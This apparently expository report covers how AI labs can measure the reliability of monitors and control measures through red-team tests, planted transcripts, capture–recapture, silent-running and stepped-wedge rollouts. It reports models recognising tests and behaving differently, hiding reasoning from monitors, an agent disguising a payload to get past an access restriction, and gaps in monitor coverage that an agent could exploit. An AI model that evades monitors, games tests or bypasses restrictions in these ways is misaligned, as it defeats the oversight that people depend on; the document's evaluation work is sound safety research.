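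An attacker can also choose its method. Suppose the 300 attempts consisted of ten kinds of attack, 30 of each. If the monitor misses none of them, its miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 10%. That is the relevant bound if a real attacker can guess which kind the monitor handles worst, because it can then use only that kind. The test gives no bound for kinds of attack the red team didn't think of. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23% for a single monitor, depending on how they prepared the test attacks.

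Deployment can differ from the test in more ordinary ways. The lab may have updated the monitor since the test, or real sessions may run for days when the test sessions lasted an hour. A careful evaluator can check most of these differences against deployment logs. The fourth premise is hard to verify mainly because of the model's own behaviour.

### Measuring attacker effort

When a good enough red team always gets through eventually, a pass-or-fail result is uninformative, but evaluators can measure how much effort that takes, usually in hours of expert work. The UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives an example. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Finding one took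 them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, about 40 times as long. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, so a pass-or-fail test would not have shown the improvement.

Even when no tester gets past a safeguard, the hours they spent can put a limit on how often bypasses would be found. Suppose five testers each spend 40 hours on a safeguard and find no bypass. If bypasses turn up at a constant rate, 200 hours without one rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3 per 200 hours, so the average time to find one is at least about 67 hours. The constant rate is a strong assumption, because testers can become more productive as they learn or less productive as they run out of ideas.

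A lab still has to compare the hours measured in a test with the effort a real attacker would spend, and AI is changing that comparison. An obstacle that takes one expert 67 hours to overcome would take 100 AI agents about 40 minutes, if each is as good as the expert and they can divide up the work. If the first person to find a method publishes it, later attackers need almost no effort. For misuse by the public, the average effort therefore matters less than the effort of the first person likely to share the result.

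AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, from 2025, asks developers to name the attackers before they test. In its five steps, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues whether the evidence and plan are good enough. Naming the attackers first is useful because a developer who has written down "a skilled amateur with a month to spare" can't later redefine the threat to fit the red team's results. The principles are about people who misuse a model, but a lab could follow the same steps to evaluate monitors on its own agents. The attacker would then be a particular model, and the lab would have to revise its description of the attacker whenever it replaced that model.

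### When a harmless outcome can stand in for a catastrophe

Counting copies of a dummy file makes sense only if a monitor that reduces them would also reduce thefts of the real one. Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure blood pressure or tumour size because waiting for deaths would take too long, and they have a standard for when this is valid. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed it in 1989. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the stand-in outcome and $T$ the true one. Then $S$ has to predict $T$, and

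$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Once we know the stand-in, learning whether the unit got the treatment adds no information about the true outcome. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the stand-in. For the lab, $Z$ is whether the monitor is on, $S$ is whether the agent copies the dummy file, and $T$ is whether a comparable agent would have stolen the real one.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a stand-in measure can mislead doctors. Heart-attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. CAST randomly assigned about 1,500 survivors to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment, so the drugs worked by the stand-in measure. After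 an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate. They evidently affected survival in a way that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

A monitor could fail Prentice's criterion in a similar way. Suppose that without the monitor, agents copy the dummy file in 20 of every 1,000 sessions, mostly through carelessness, and 10% of those sessions, or 2, would have ended in a real theft. With the monitor on, agents copy the file in only 5 sessions, but those that still do have learned to be careful, and 60% of those sessions, or 3, would have ended in a real theft. Thefts would rise by half even though copying, the stand-in for theft, fell by 75%.

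The lab cannot check the criterion directly, because it would need data on real catastrophes with the monitor on and off. The nearest substitute is to check one stand-in against a more realistic one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) for a score that multiplies three components: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and skill at evading monitors. They calculated the score for 13 models from 29 tasks that need relatively few resources. They then ran the models through 400 longer simulated cases and counted a failure when a model completed a harmful objective undetected by the monitor. Across models, the score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84.

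This supports using the score as an easy way to rank models, but it is weaker support for using it to judge a safeguard. Across individual scenarios rather than averages, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Some agreement is also expected because both measures involve evading a monitor. In CAST, irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not reduce deaths. Similarly, a correlation across untreated models can't show that lowering the score would reduce the failures it predicts. The failures were also simulated, so whether the score predicts failures in real deployment remains untested.

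### Models that recognise a test

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of how well models recognise tests, compares evaluation awareness with a familiar effect in psychology, where people behave differently because they know they are being studied. How much it matters depends on what the evaluators want to measure. To measure the miss rate, a red team instructs the model to attack, so recognising the test changes little unless the model deliberately attacks badly. The attempt rate is much more vulnerable, because evaluators estimate it by giving the model an ordinary task with an opportunity for sabotage and seeing whether it takes the opportunity. A model that recognises the set-up can behave well until the test is over.

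*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the latter kind, which AISI ran on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and got a task such as choosing a monitor or producing training data for another model. In many scenarios, the work would have changed the other model's values or made it less inclined to protect itself, and in some, the model to be changed was the tested model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the human user and simulated the computer system's responses.

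Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with research that they classed as inappropriate. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people checked a sample of these and judged every one to be a false alarm. Nobody knows how much subtle sabotage the grader would have missed, because there was no confirmed case to calibrate it on.

They also checked how realistic the simulation was, using logs of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in those logs and ran them again through the simulator, which gave them pairs of real and simulated sessions with the same kind of work. They then showed models one session of each type and asked which was the test. Simulated sessions of ordinary work were hard to tell from real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62%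 of the time.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognize as tests, and all the models in the comparison rated them as more test-like than real use. The environment was the same, so the likely reason is the task, since few real users ask a model to help change its own values. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable and does not always invalidate the result. A deployed model that got the same strange request from a real user might also suspect a test, and behave as it had in the evaluation. This argument holds only if the model has no clue beyond the task to whether the situation is real, and a careful saboteur would look for one.

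The model that ran the simulated test could rewind the conversation and try another approach when the model being tested refused or mentioned a test. A transcript that never mentions testing might therefore have had several earlier branches that did. Souly and colleagues reported separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches. Across all the scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

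Those rates now look low. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

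If a model often suspects that it is being tested, discarding the affected sessions can leave evaluators with little evidence. Suppose they run 1,000 sessions with an opportunity for sabotage and the model never takes it. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the attempt rate. If they discard every session in which the model mentioned a possible test, and it did so in 17.1% of them, 829 sessions remain and the bound hardly changes. If it did so in 96%, only 40 remain and the bound rises to about 7%. Discarding sessions this way is crude, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea. The remaining 40 may also be the ones in which the opportunity was too dull to arouse suspicion.

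### What recognition changes

Far fewer people have measured how much noticing a test changes a model's behaviour than have measured how often models notice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for this gap. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema found little or nothing in the report on whether the affected choices became better or worse, or by how much.

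*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

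OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were those that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

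The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. In the added line, peralice told the model both that it was being tested and that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hinted that cheating would count against it. Fable 5.2 may have responded to this hint about the objective, much as OpenAI's agents did. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks were different, but a third arm with a line that mentions only a benchmark would be an easy way to test it.

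Given Hsu and Arnesen's result, labs testing control measures should not assume that a model always behaves better in tests than in real work. If an agent wrongly believes that a test rewards finishing the task by any means, it may ignore restrictions that it would respect in real work. The lab would then overestimate the attempt rate. A lab needs to know the direction of the gap between test behavior and real behavior before it corrects for it, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track this gap directly.

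OpenAI also builds tests from production traffic, which avoids much of the problem of unconvincing scenarios. The researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement, so everything the new model reads beforehand really happened. The method works best for single replies, because once an agent does something the older model didn't do, the evaluators have to simulate everything that follows. Past traffic also contains few of the high-stakes opportunities that matter most for sabotage.

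Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating it as an important sign of misalignment, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing the people it attacked were simulated. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation is dangerous in deployment. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence.

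### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Most estimates of evaluation awareness depend on the model mentioning it. Researchers search the transcript, including the model's written reasoning before it acts, for remarks about being tested. Monitors also depend on this reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that the reasoning doesn't have to faithfully describe how the model reached its decision, as long as an observer can use it to identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm.

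AISI's December results suggest that models are getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. When not allowed to write out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that the researchers estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not know how often models do this without being told to. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that their latest models are harder to monitor through their reasoning than earlier ones.

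In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present, which left the monitor less to read. A catch rate measured on agents that don't know about the monitor may therefore be too high for agents that do. Evaluators can easily check for this by running the same attacks with and without a notice that a monitor is present.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Monitoring is less promising for detecting evaluation awareness, because noticing a test takes very little reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a version of Mythos that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Researchers found out only by examining its internal activity, which outside evaluators often cannot do.

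## Planted cases and second detectors in live operation

Measuring a monitor on live traffic avoids one weakness of staged tests, because the agents are doing their ordinary work. But nobody knows how many harmful actions the traffic contains, so a lab can't calculate the miss rate from the number of flags alone. Two methods address this while keeping the protection on. The lab can plant a known number of harmful-looking records and count how many the monitor finds. It can also compare two detectors and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many harmful actions both missed.

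### Airport screening

Airports have used planted cases for years. X-ray machines occasionally project the image of a gun or bomb onto the scan of a real passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener notices. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, describes the American version. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, requires airports to review the results every month and to retrain any screener who finds less than a target percentage of the images. Staff also use the results to replace images that are too easy and to check whether the ones screeners often miss are unrealistically hard.

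Continuous planting can reveal problems that a short test would miss. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study that used projected images to track screeners' performance through their shifts. When the workload was high, the catch rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell increasingly fast as the shift went on.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial. A screener who has learned to spot the visual flaws may still miss a real bomb. Planting also changes the performance it measures. People miss more of what they rarely see, so regular fake bombs probably make screeners better at finding real ones. A lab that plants cases for a month and then stops shouldn't assume that month's catch rate still holds.

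The planting system can also fail without anyone noticing. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. TSA officials blamed new X-ray machines that could not run the software and older ones whose results staff had to upload by hand.

A projected image tests only the person at the screen. To test the whole checkpoint, US inspectors pose as passengers and carry dummy weapons through it. In one round of tests, screeners missed the item in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015), which puts the catch rate between 1% and 12% with 95% confidence. The testers had an advantage over most real attackers because they know exactly what the screening protocols are, according to a former TSA head's testimony to Congress, quoted by Good Morning America. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office ran the tests, blamed the failures on technology,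 procedures and human error, according to a US House hearing record. Two years later the results were still poor, though a source told Good Morning America that they had improved.

The TSA's covert tests show how easily screeners can recognise a planted case. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran them. GAO's second *Aviation Security* report (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, testers from headquarters consistently measured lower catch rates than local testers. The rates are classified, but GAO's auditors found likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised the tests because the local team always used the same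 bag.

### Planting cases in an AI lab's traffic

Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on the system that monitors its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. A first monitor flags suspicious transcripts. A second stage discards about 95% of the flags and sends a researcher summaries of the rest, around 30 a week. Staff mixed five transcripts from a red-team exercise into one day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them.

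Four out of five is compatible with a true catch rate from 28% to 99%. Anthropic says it regularly changes the second stage's filters without checking how this affects the catch rate, so even a precise figure would soon be out of date. It did not run the same test on the second stage of its other monitor, which reads only the model's output.

A larger version would add little work for the reviewers. Suppose the six-division lab plants 6 transcripts a week, or 300 over 50 weeks. The monitor flags 270 of them, which adds five or six flags a week to the reviewers' usual 60. The reviewers recognise 216 of the 270 as serious. The whole process therefore misses 28% of the planted transcripts, give or take 5 percentage points, although the monitor alone misses only 10%.

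The lab has to plant the transcripts upstream of every filter, including the sampling that decides which traffic the monitor reads. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. The blogger adds that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a planted transcript there contained a single harmful step, the monitor would see that step about once in 500 tries. An evaluator who gave the transcript directly to the monitor would bypass the sampling and miss this gap.

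Human review needs testing for the same reason. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

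Planting is fairly safe when the monitor works offline, because nothing in a transcript runs. If the monitor is a classifier that blocks actions in real time, the lab would have to disconnect the tool that carries out the planted action, in case the classifier lets it through. Someone outside the review team should also hold the list of planted cases, so that a reviewer who finds one doesn't shut down a division in response to what looks like a real incident.

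The working agent takes no part in a planted transcript, so its evaluation awareness does not matter. The monitor's evaluation awareness might matter if the monitor is a language model that can tell synthetic transcripts from real ones. As with a red-team test, the catch rate applies only to attacks like those used. Anthropic's current first-stage monitor flagged all five of the red-team transcripts but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

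### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Planted cases measure how the monitor handles attacks that staff thought of. To estimate how many real cases it misses, a lab can use capture–recapture, a method from ecology. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

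Suppose a monitor flags 200 genuine cases of misbehaviour over some period. Staff independently report 40, and 30 of these are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught 75% of the cases that staff noticed. If it caught the same share of all cases, its 200 flags are 75% of the total, which is therefore about 267. In general,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap. The two lists contain 210 different cases, so neither the monitor nor the staff saw about 57.

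The uncertainty is large even if every assumption holds. Chapman's correction, a standard one for small samples, gives an estimated total of 265 with a 95% interval of roughly 223 to 307, so the number of cases nobody saw could be anywhere from 13 to 97.

The bigger problem is that the two detectors may notice the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 440 cases, 240 of them obvious and 200 subtle. The monitor flags 75% of the obvious ones (180) and 10% of the subtle ones (20). Staff report one in six of the obvious ones (40) and none of the subtle ones. If the monitor also flagged 30 of those 40, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still 267. That estimate implies 57 unseen cases, but there are actually 230, and the monitor's true catch rate is 45%.

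There could also have been 2,000 subtle cases, of which the monitor flagged 1%. The lists would again look the same, so no amount of analysis of these three numbers can settle which story is true. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two detectors' average catch rates, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance of their catch rates across cases, then for large samples

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}/(p_1p_2)}.$$

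This is the same covariance that makes two monitors miss more attacks together than their separate miss rates would suggest. When it is positive, the estimate is too low. It can also be negative, for instance if staff don't report what they know the monitor has already flagged, and the estimate is then too high.

A second detector can miss many of the same cases as the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer. On one benchmark, the newer detector missed 36% of the AI texts that the older one missed, but only 4% of those that the older one caught. The researchers dropped the newer detector from their estimate of how much web text AI produces.

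Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on a related problem with a known answer. An AI agent's actions leave traces in several logs, each of which loses some records, and the task is to estimate how many actions the agent took in total. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that forwards the logs. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. If those are counted as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's preset 90% target.

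That success depended on comparing the logs with a different kind of record, the state of the files and messages at the end of the session. With only the two logs, which lost records at the same moments, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record could not capture. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals hardly widened, so a user would have had no warning that the method had failed.

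This suggests choosing a second detector that works differently from the first. If the main monitor reads transcripts, a detector that checks network traffic or compares files before and after the session would be better than another model reading the same transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes AI judges that searched 8,600 real coding transcripts for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight. Judges like these could find cases that a monitor missed, but the overlap between their findings and those of a similar monitor would be poor evidence about the total number of cases.

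### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each conversation within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. It assigns suspicious cases a category and a severity, and people review them. Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unmonitored, mainly from unusual or local setups.

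Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of agent trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did during a task. None of the real conversations triggered a highest-severity alert, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from red-teaming.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously bad. It eventually settled on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the instructions made such cases less common but did not eliminate them.

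The monitor raised no top-severity alerts. If it read 20 million trajectories, the rule of three puts the rate of such alerts below about 1 in 7 million. To turn that into a bound on scheming, we need to know what fraction of scheming the monitor would flag. The small gap in coverage also matters more than its size suggests, because up to 20,000 trajectories would fall in it, and an agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would have a reason to use the setups it doesn't cover.

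OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence about the monitor's catch rate. In a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the monitor performed perfectly, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real deployment in several ways. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed.

Capture–recapture shows how little the second finding establishes. If every staff report is also on the monitor's list, the overlap $m$ equals $n_2$, so the formula reduces to $\hat N = n_1$, an estimate that the monitor missed nothing, whether employees reported 3 cases or 3,000. The uncertainty depends heavily on the number of staff reports, which the IT Brief account doesn't give. With 10 reports, all flagged, the monitor could still be missing up to 26% of the kind of cases staff report, and with 100 the limit falls to about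 3%.

Even a very large number of reports would not answer GovAI's objection that the match "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". Suppose there are 480 obvious cases and 500 subtle ones, and the monitor flags all of the obvious cases but only 20 of the subtle ones. Employees report 30 cases, all obvious. Because the monitor also flagged all 30, capture–recapture would estimate the total at 500, when it is actually 980 and the monitor has missed almost half.

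OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted evaluations and red-teaming. Publishing the number of staff reports at each severity would be an easy first step, but outsiders would learn much more if OpenAI planted cases in the same traffic.

### Running a new monitor silently

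When a lab wants to replace a monitor, it can run the new one on the same live traffic while the old one remains active. The new monitor records what it would flag but blocks nothing. Reviewers then check the sessions that only one monitor flagged, along with a sample of those that both flagged.

Suppose both monitors catch the same 60 real cases, the old one alone catches another 20, and the new one alone catches another 40. The new monitor has caught 100 and the old one 80, so the new one catches 25% more. This comparison is valid whatever the total number of real cases, because the total cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't give an absolute miss rate, because cases that both monitors missed appear in neither count. If the lab switched the old monitor off, it would lose the 20 cases that only the old one catches, which may be a good reason to keep both.

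Comparing only the number of flags from two monitors is much less useful than reviewing the sessions on which they disagree. Anthropic changed its first-stage monitor to one that reasons in writing before it decides, and the share of internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The catch rate on synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour rose from 92% to 100%, but on seven real transcripts that staff had picked out as reckless or risky, the new monitor flagged five and the old one six. Presumably some of the extra flags are real catches and many are false alarms. Reviewing the sessions on which the monitors disagreed would show the proportion of each.

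Silent running works less well for measures that block actions. Once the old classifier stops an agent, the new one can't be tested on what the agent would have done next. The new classifier also can't run entirely silently, because the lab has to respond if it flags a serious attack in progress. The lab can still record which classifier flagged the attack and count the case in the comparison.

### Letting some flagged cases through

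Companies that detect payment fraud have a related problem. After they block a payment, they usually can't find out whether it was fraudulent. Some therefore let a small random share of flagged payments through and wait to see whether the cardholders dispute them.

Suppose a company flags 10,000 payments, lets 1% of them through, and 60 of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent. Then about 6,000 of the flagged payments were probably fraudulent, because each payment let through represents 100 flagged ones. If cardholders also dispute 2,000 payments that the company never flagged, about 8,000 payments were fraudulent in total, and the system flagged 75% of them. To learn this, the company had to let through 60 fraudulent payments, which it can refund.

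An AI lab could do the same with blocked actions, but it would learn less, because nobody files a dispute after subtle sabotage. It would also be running the unsafe counterfactual on a small scale. A reasonable limit is to allow only actions whose damage the lab could detect and fully undo itself. The lab could then let an agent open a forbidden but harmless file or delete one that has a backup, but not do anything that reaches people outside the lab, copies secrets, alters the monitoring or changes another model's training. The agent that disguised its payload to get past an access restriction had already exceeded this limit, since nobody could know beforehand what it would do with the access.

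Letting severe cases through would teach the lab very little anyway. If its monitor blocks three would-be catastrophes a year and the lab releases a random 1% of them, it would cause a catastrophe about every 33 years and learn almost nothing in between.

A safer use of the same idea is to have people review a sample of the flags that automatic filters discard, because this lets nothing through that would otherwise have been stopped. At Anthropic, the first-stage monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on. Suppose a filter in the six-division lab discards 570 flags a week, and reviewers read 20 of those at random. If they find 5 real cases in a year, the filter is probably discarding about 140 real cases a year.

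## Stepped-wedge rollouts

A lab often can't install a new control measure everywhere on the same day. A stepped-wedge rollout makes the staggered installation an experiment. Every group starts without the measure, and the groups get it one after another in random order until all have it. Medical researchers use the design mostly to test changes in how hospitals and clinics work. Watson and Hooper (2025), in *Grand rounds in methodology*, counted 208 articles with "stepped-wedge" in the title in 2024, up from 25 in 2014.

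Suppose the six-division lab already has a monitor and access limits, and wants to add a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they run. The older measures stay on throughout. Starting in week 2, one more division gets the classifier each week, in an order the lab chooses at random. In the table, 0 is a week without the classifier and 1 is a week with it.

| Division | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
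|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table has 21 cells without the new layer and 21 with it. The lab can compare each division before and after its switch, and in weeks 2 to 6 it can also compare divisions that have the layer with those still waiting for it. The most careful managers can't volunteer to go first. The agents are doing their ordinary work, so they have no test to recognise.

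### The standard model

Most analysts fit some version of this model:

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_j + \delta X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of precursor events in division $i$ in week $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is the 0 or 1 from the table.

- $\alpha_i$, the division effect, removes lasting differences between divisions, such as one division doing riskier work than the rest.
- $\beta_j$, the period effect, removes anything that changes in all divisions at once, such as a holiday week.
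- $\delta$ is the effect of the new layer, which the lab wants to know.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error, the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

Neither $\alpha_i$ nor $\beta_j$ accounts for a change that affects only one division in one week. If division B happens to start a risky project in week 5, the layer will look worse than it is. The lottery makes such coincidences as likely to make the layer look better as worse, but with only six divisions, a single coincidence can still distort the result.

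The period effect matters because cells with the layer come an average of 2.7 weeks later than cells without it. Suppose the layer does nothing, but precursor events fall steadily from 20 per division in week 1 to 14 in week 7 because staff are learning to write better instructions. The cells without the layer then average 18.3 events and the cells with it 15.7, so a useless layer appears to cut events by about 15%. Adding the period effect brings the estimate back to zero. For this reason, the reporting standard for these trials, *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2018), leaves the raw outcomes in the two conditions off its list of what an abstract should report.

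### What six divisions can detect

Each half of the table covers 210,000 sessions. At 2 precursor events per 1,000 sessions, the lab expects about 420 events without the new layer, and 210 with it if the layer halves them. If the measured reduction is 50%, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to about 62%. Leaving out the division and period effects would narrow it to 41% to 58%, but would also remove the protection against confounding. These intervals assume that the events are independent, and they would be wider if the events come in clusters.

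The same rollout is almost useless for measuring the layer's effect on catastrophes. At the assumed rate of 1 per million sessions, the lab expects 0.21 catastrophes in the half without the layer, so there is an 81% chance of seeing none there. The true expected number is lower, because the assumed rate is for a lab with no protection and this lab still has its older measures. The lab would therefore most likely see no catastrophes whether the layer prevented all of them or none. The design can measure effects on precursors, but any conclusion about catastrophes depends on how good a stand-in the precursors are.

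The lab also has to count precursor events the same way in every cell. If the new layer is a monitor and the lab counts the monitor's flags, events will seem to jump in each division as soon as the monitor starts running there. The lab needs a counting method that runs everywhere from week 1, and the people who judge borderline cases shouldn't know which divisions have the layer.

If the layer blocks actions, counting attempts separately from completed events helps show whether it also deters attempts. Either blocking or deterrence could reduce completed events, whereas a fall in attempts would point to deterrence. Red-team tests can't measure deterrence, but a stepped-wedge rollout lets the lab estimate it from real work.

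### Two trials of police training

Police forces have a similar mix of common and rare events. Officers in England and Wales recorded about 659,000 uses of force in the year to March 2023, but intentionally fired guns at people only ten times. Researchers have therefore evaluated police training by measuring how often officers use force.

In 2019, the police department in Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers to calm tense encounters. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues evaluated the training in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (2020). According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, the researchers sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups with similar numbers of officers and similar crime and arrest rates. They then drew lots to decide which group would start in February,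 which in May and which in September.

The trained divisions used force on 28% fewer people than divisions still waiting for the training. Injuries fell by 26% among citizens and 36% among officers. In 2018, the year before the training, officers used force on 458 people, and 124 citizens and 80 officers reported injuries. PERF, the police research organisation that developed the training, quotes Engel as saying that the declines went beyond any change in arrest patterns.

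The lottery supports these results less than the number of divisions suggests, because the nine divisions were trained in only three groups. Three groups can go in only six orders, so a statistical test based on the lottery alone could not produce a p-value below 1 in 6. The reported significance depends instead on the regression's assumptions about how much the counts vary by chance. The last group also finished training in November 2019, but the data ran until April 2020, so the researchers had no untrained division to compare with for the final five months, which included the start of the pandemic. A repeat elsewhere would help, and the National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* describes a study in Indianapolis as the first replication.

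A trial in Avon and Somerset, in south-west England, had many more steps. In *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police*, Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues (2024) followed 1,843 officers for 52 weeks. About 35 officers a week took a new two-day course based on role play. The researchers also had records for the 48 weeks before the trial. In an average week of the trial, 11.2% of untrained officers used force at least once. Training cut this share by 8.0% to 10.9%, depending on the model. The share of officers involved in an incident that injured a member of the public fell by about a third, and injuries to officers did not change significantly.

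The 8.0% figure comes from a model with a separate effect for each week of the study, as in the standard model above. The 10.9% figure comes from a model that assumes the same seasonal pattern in both years. The lower figure seems safer because its model assumes less about time.

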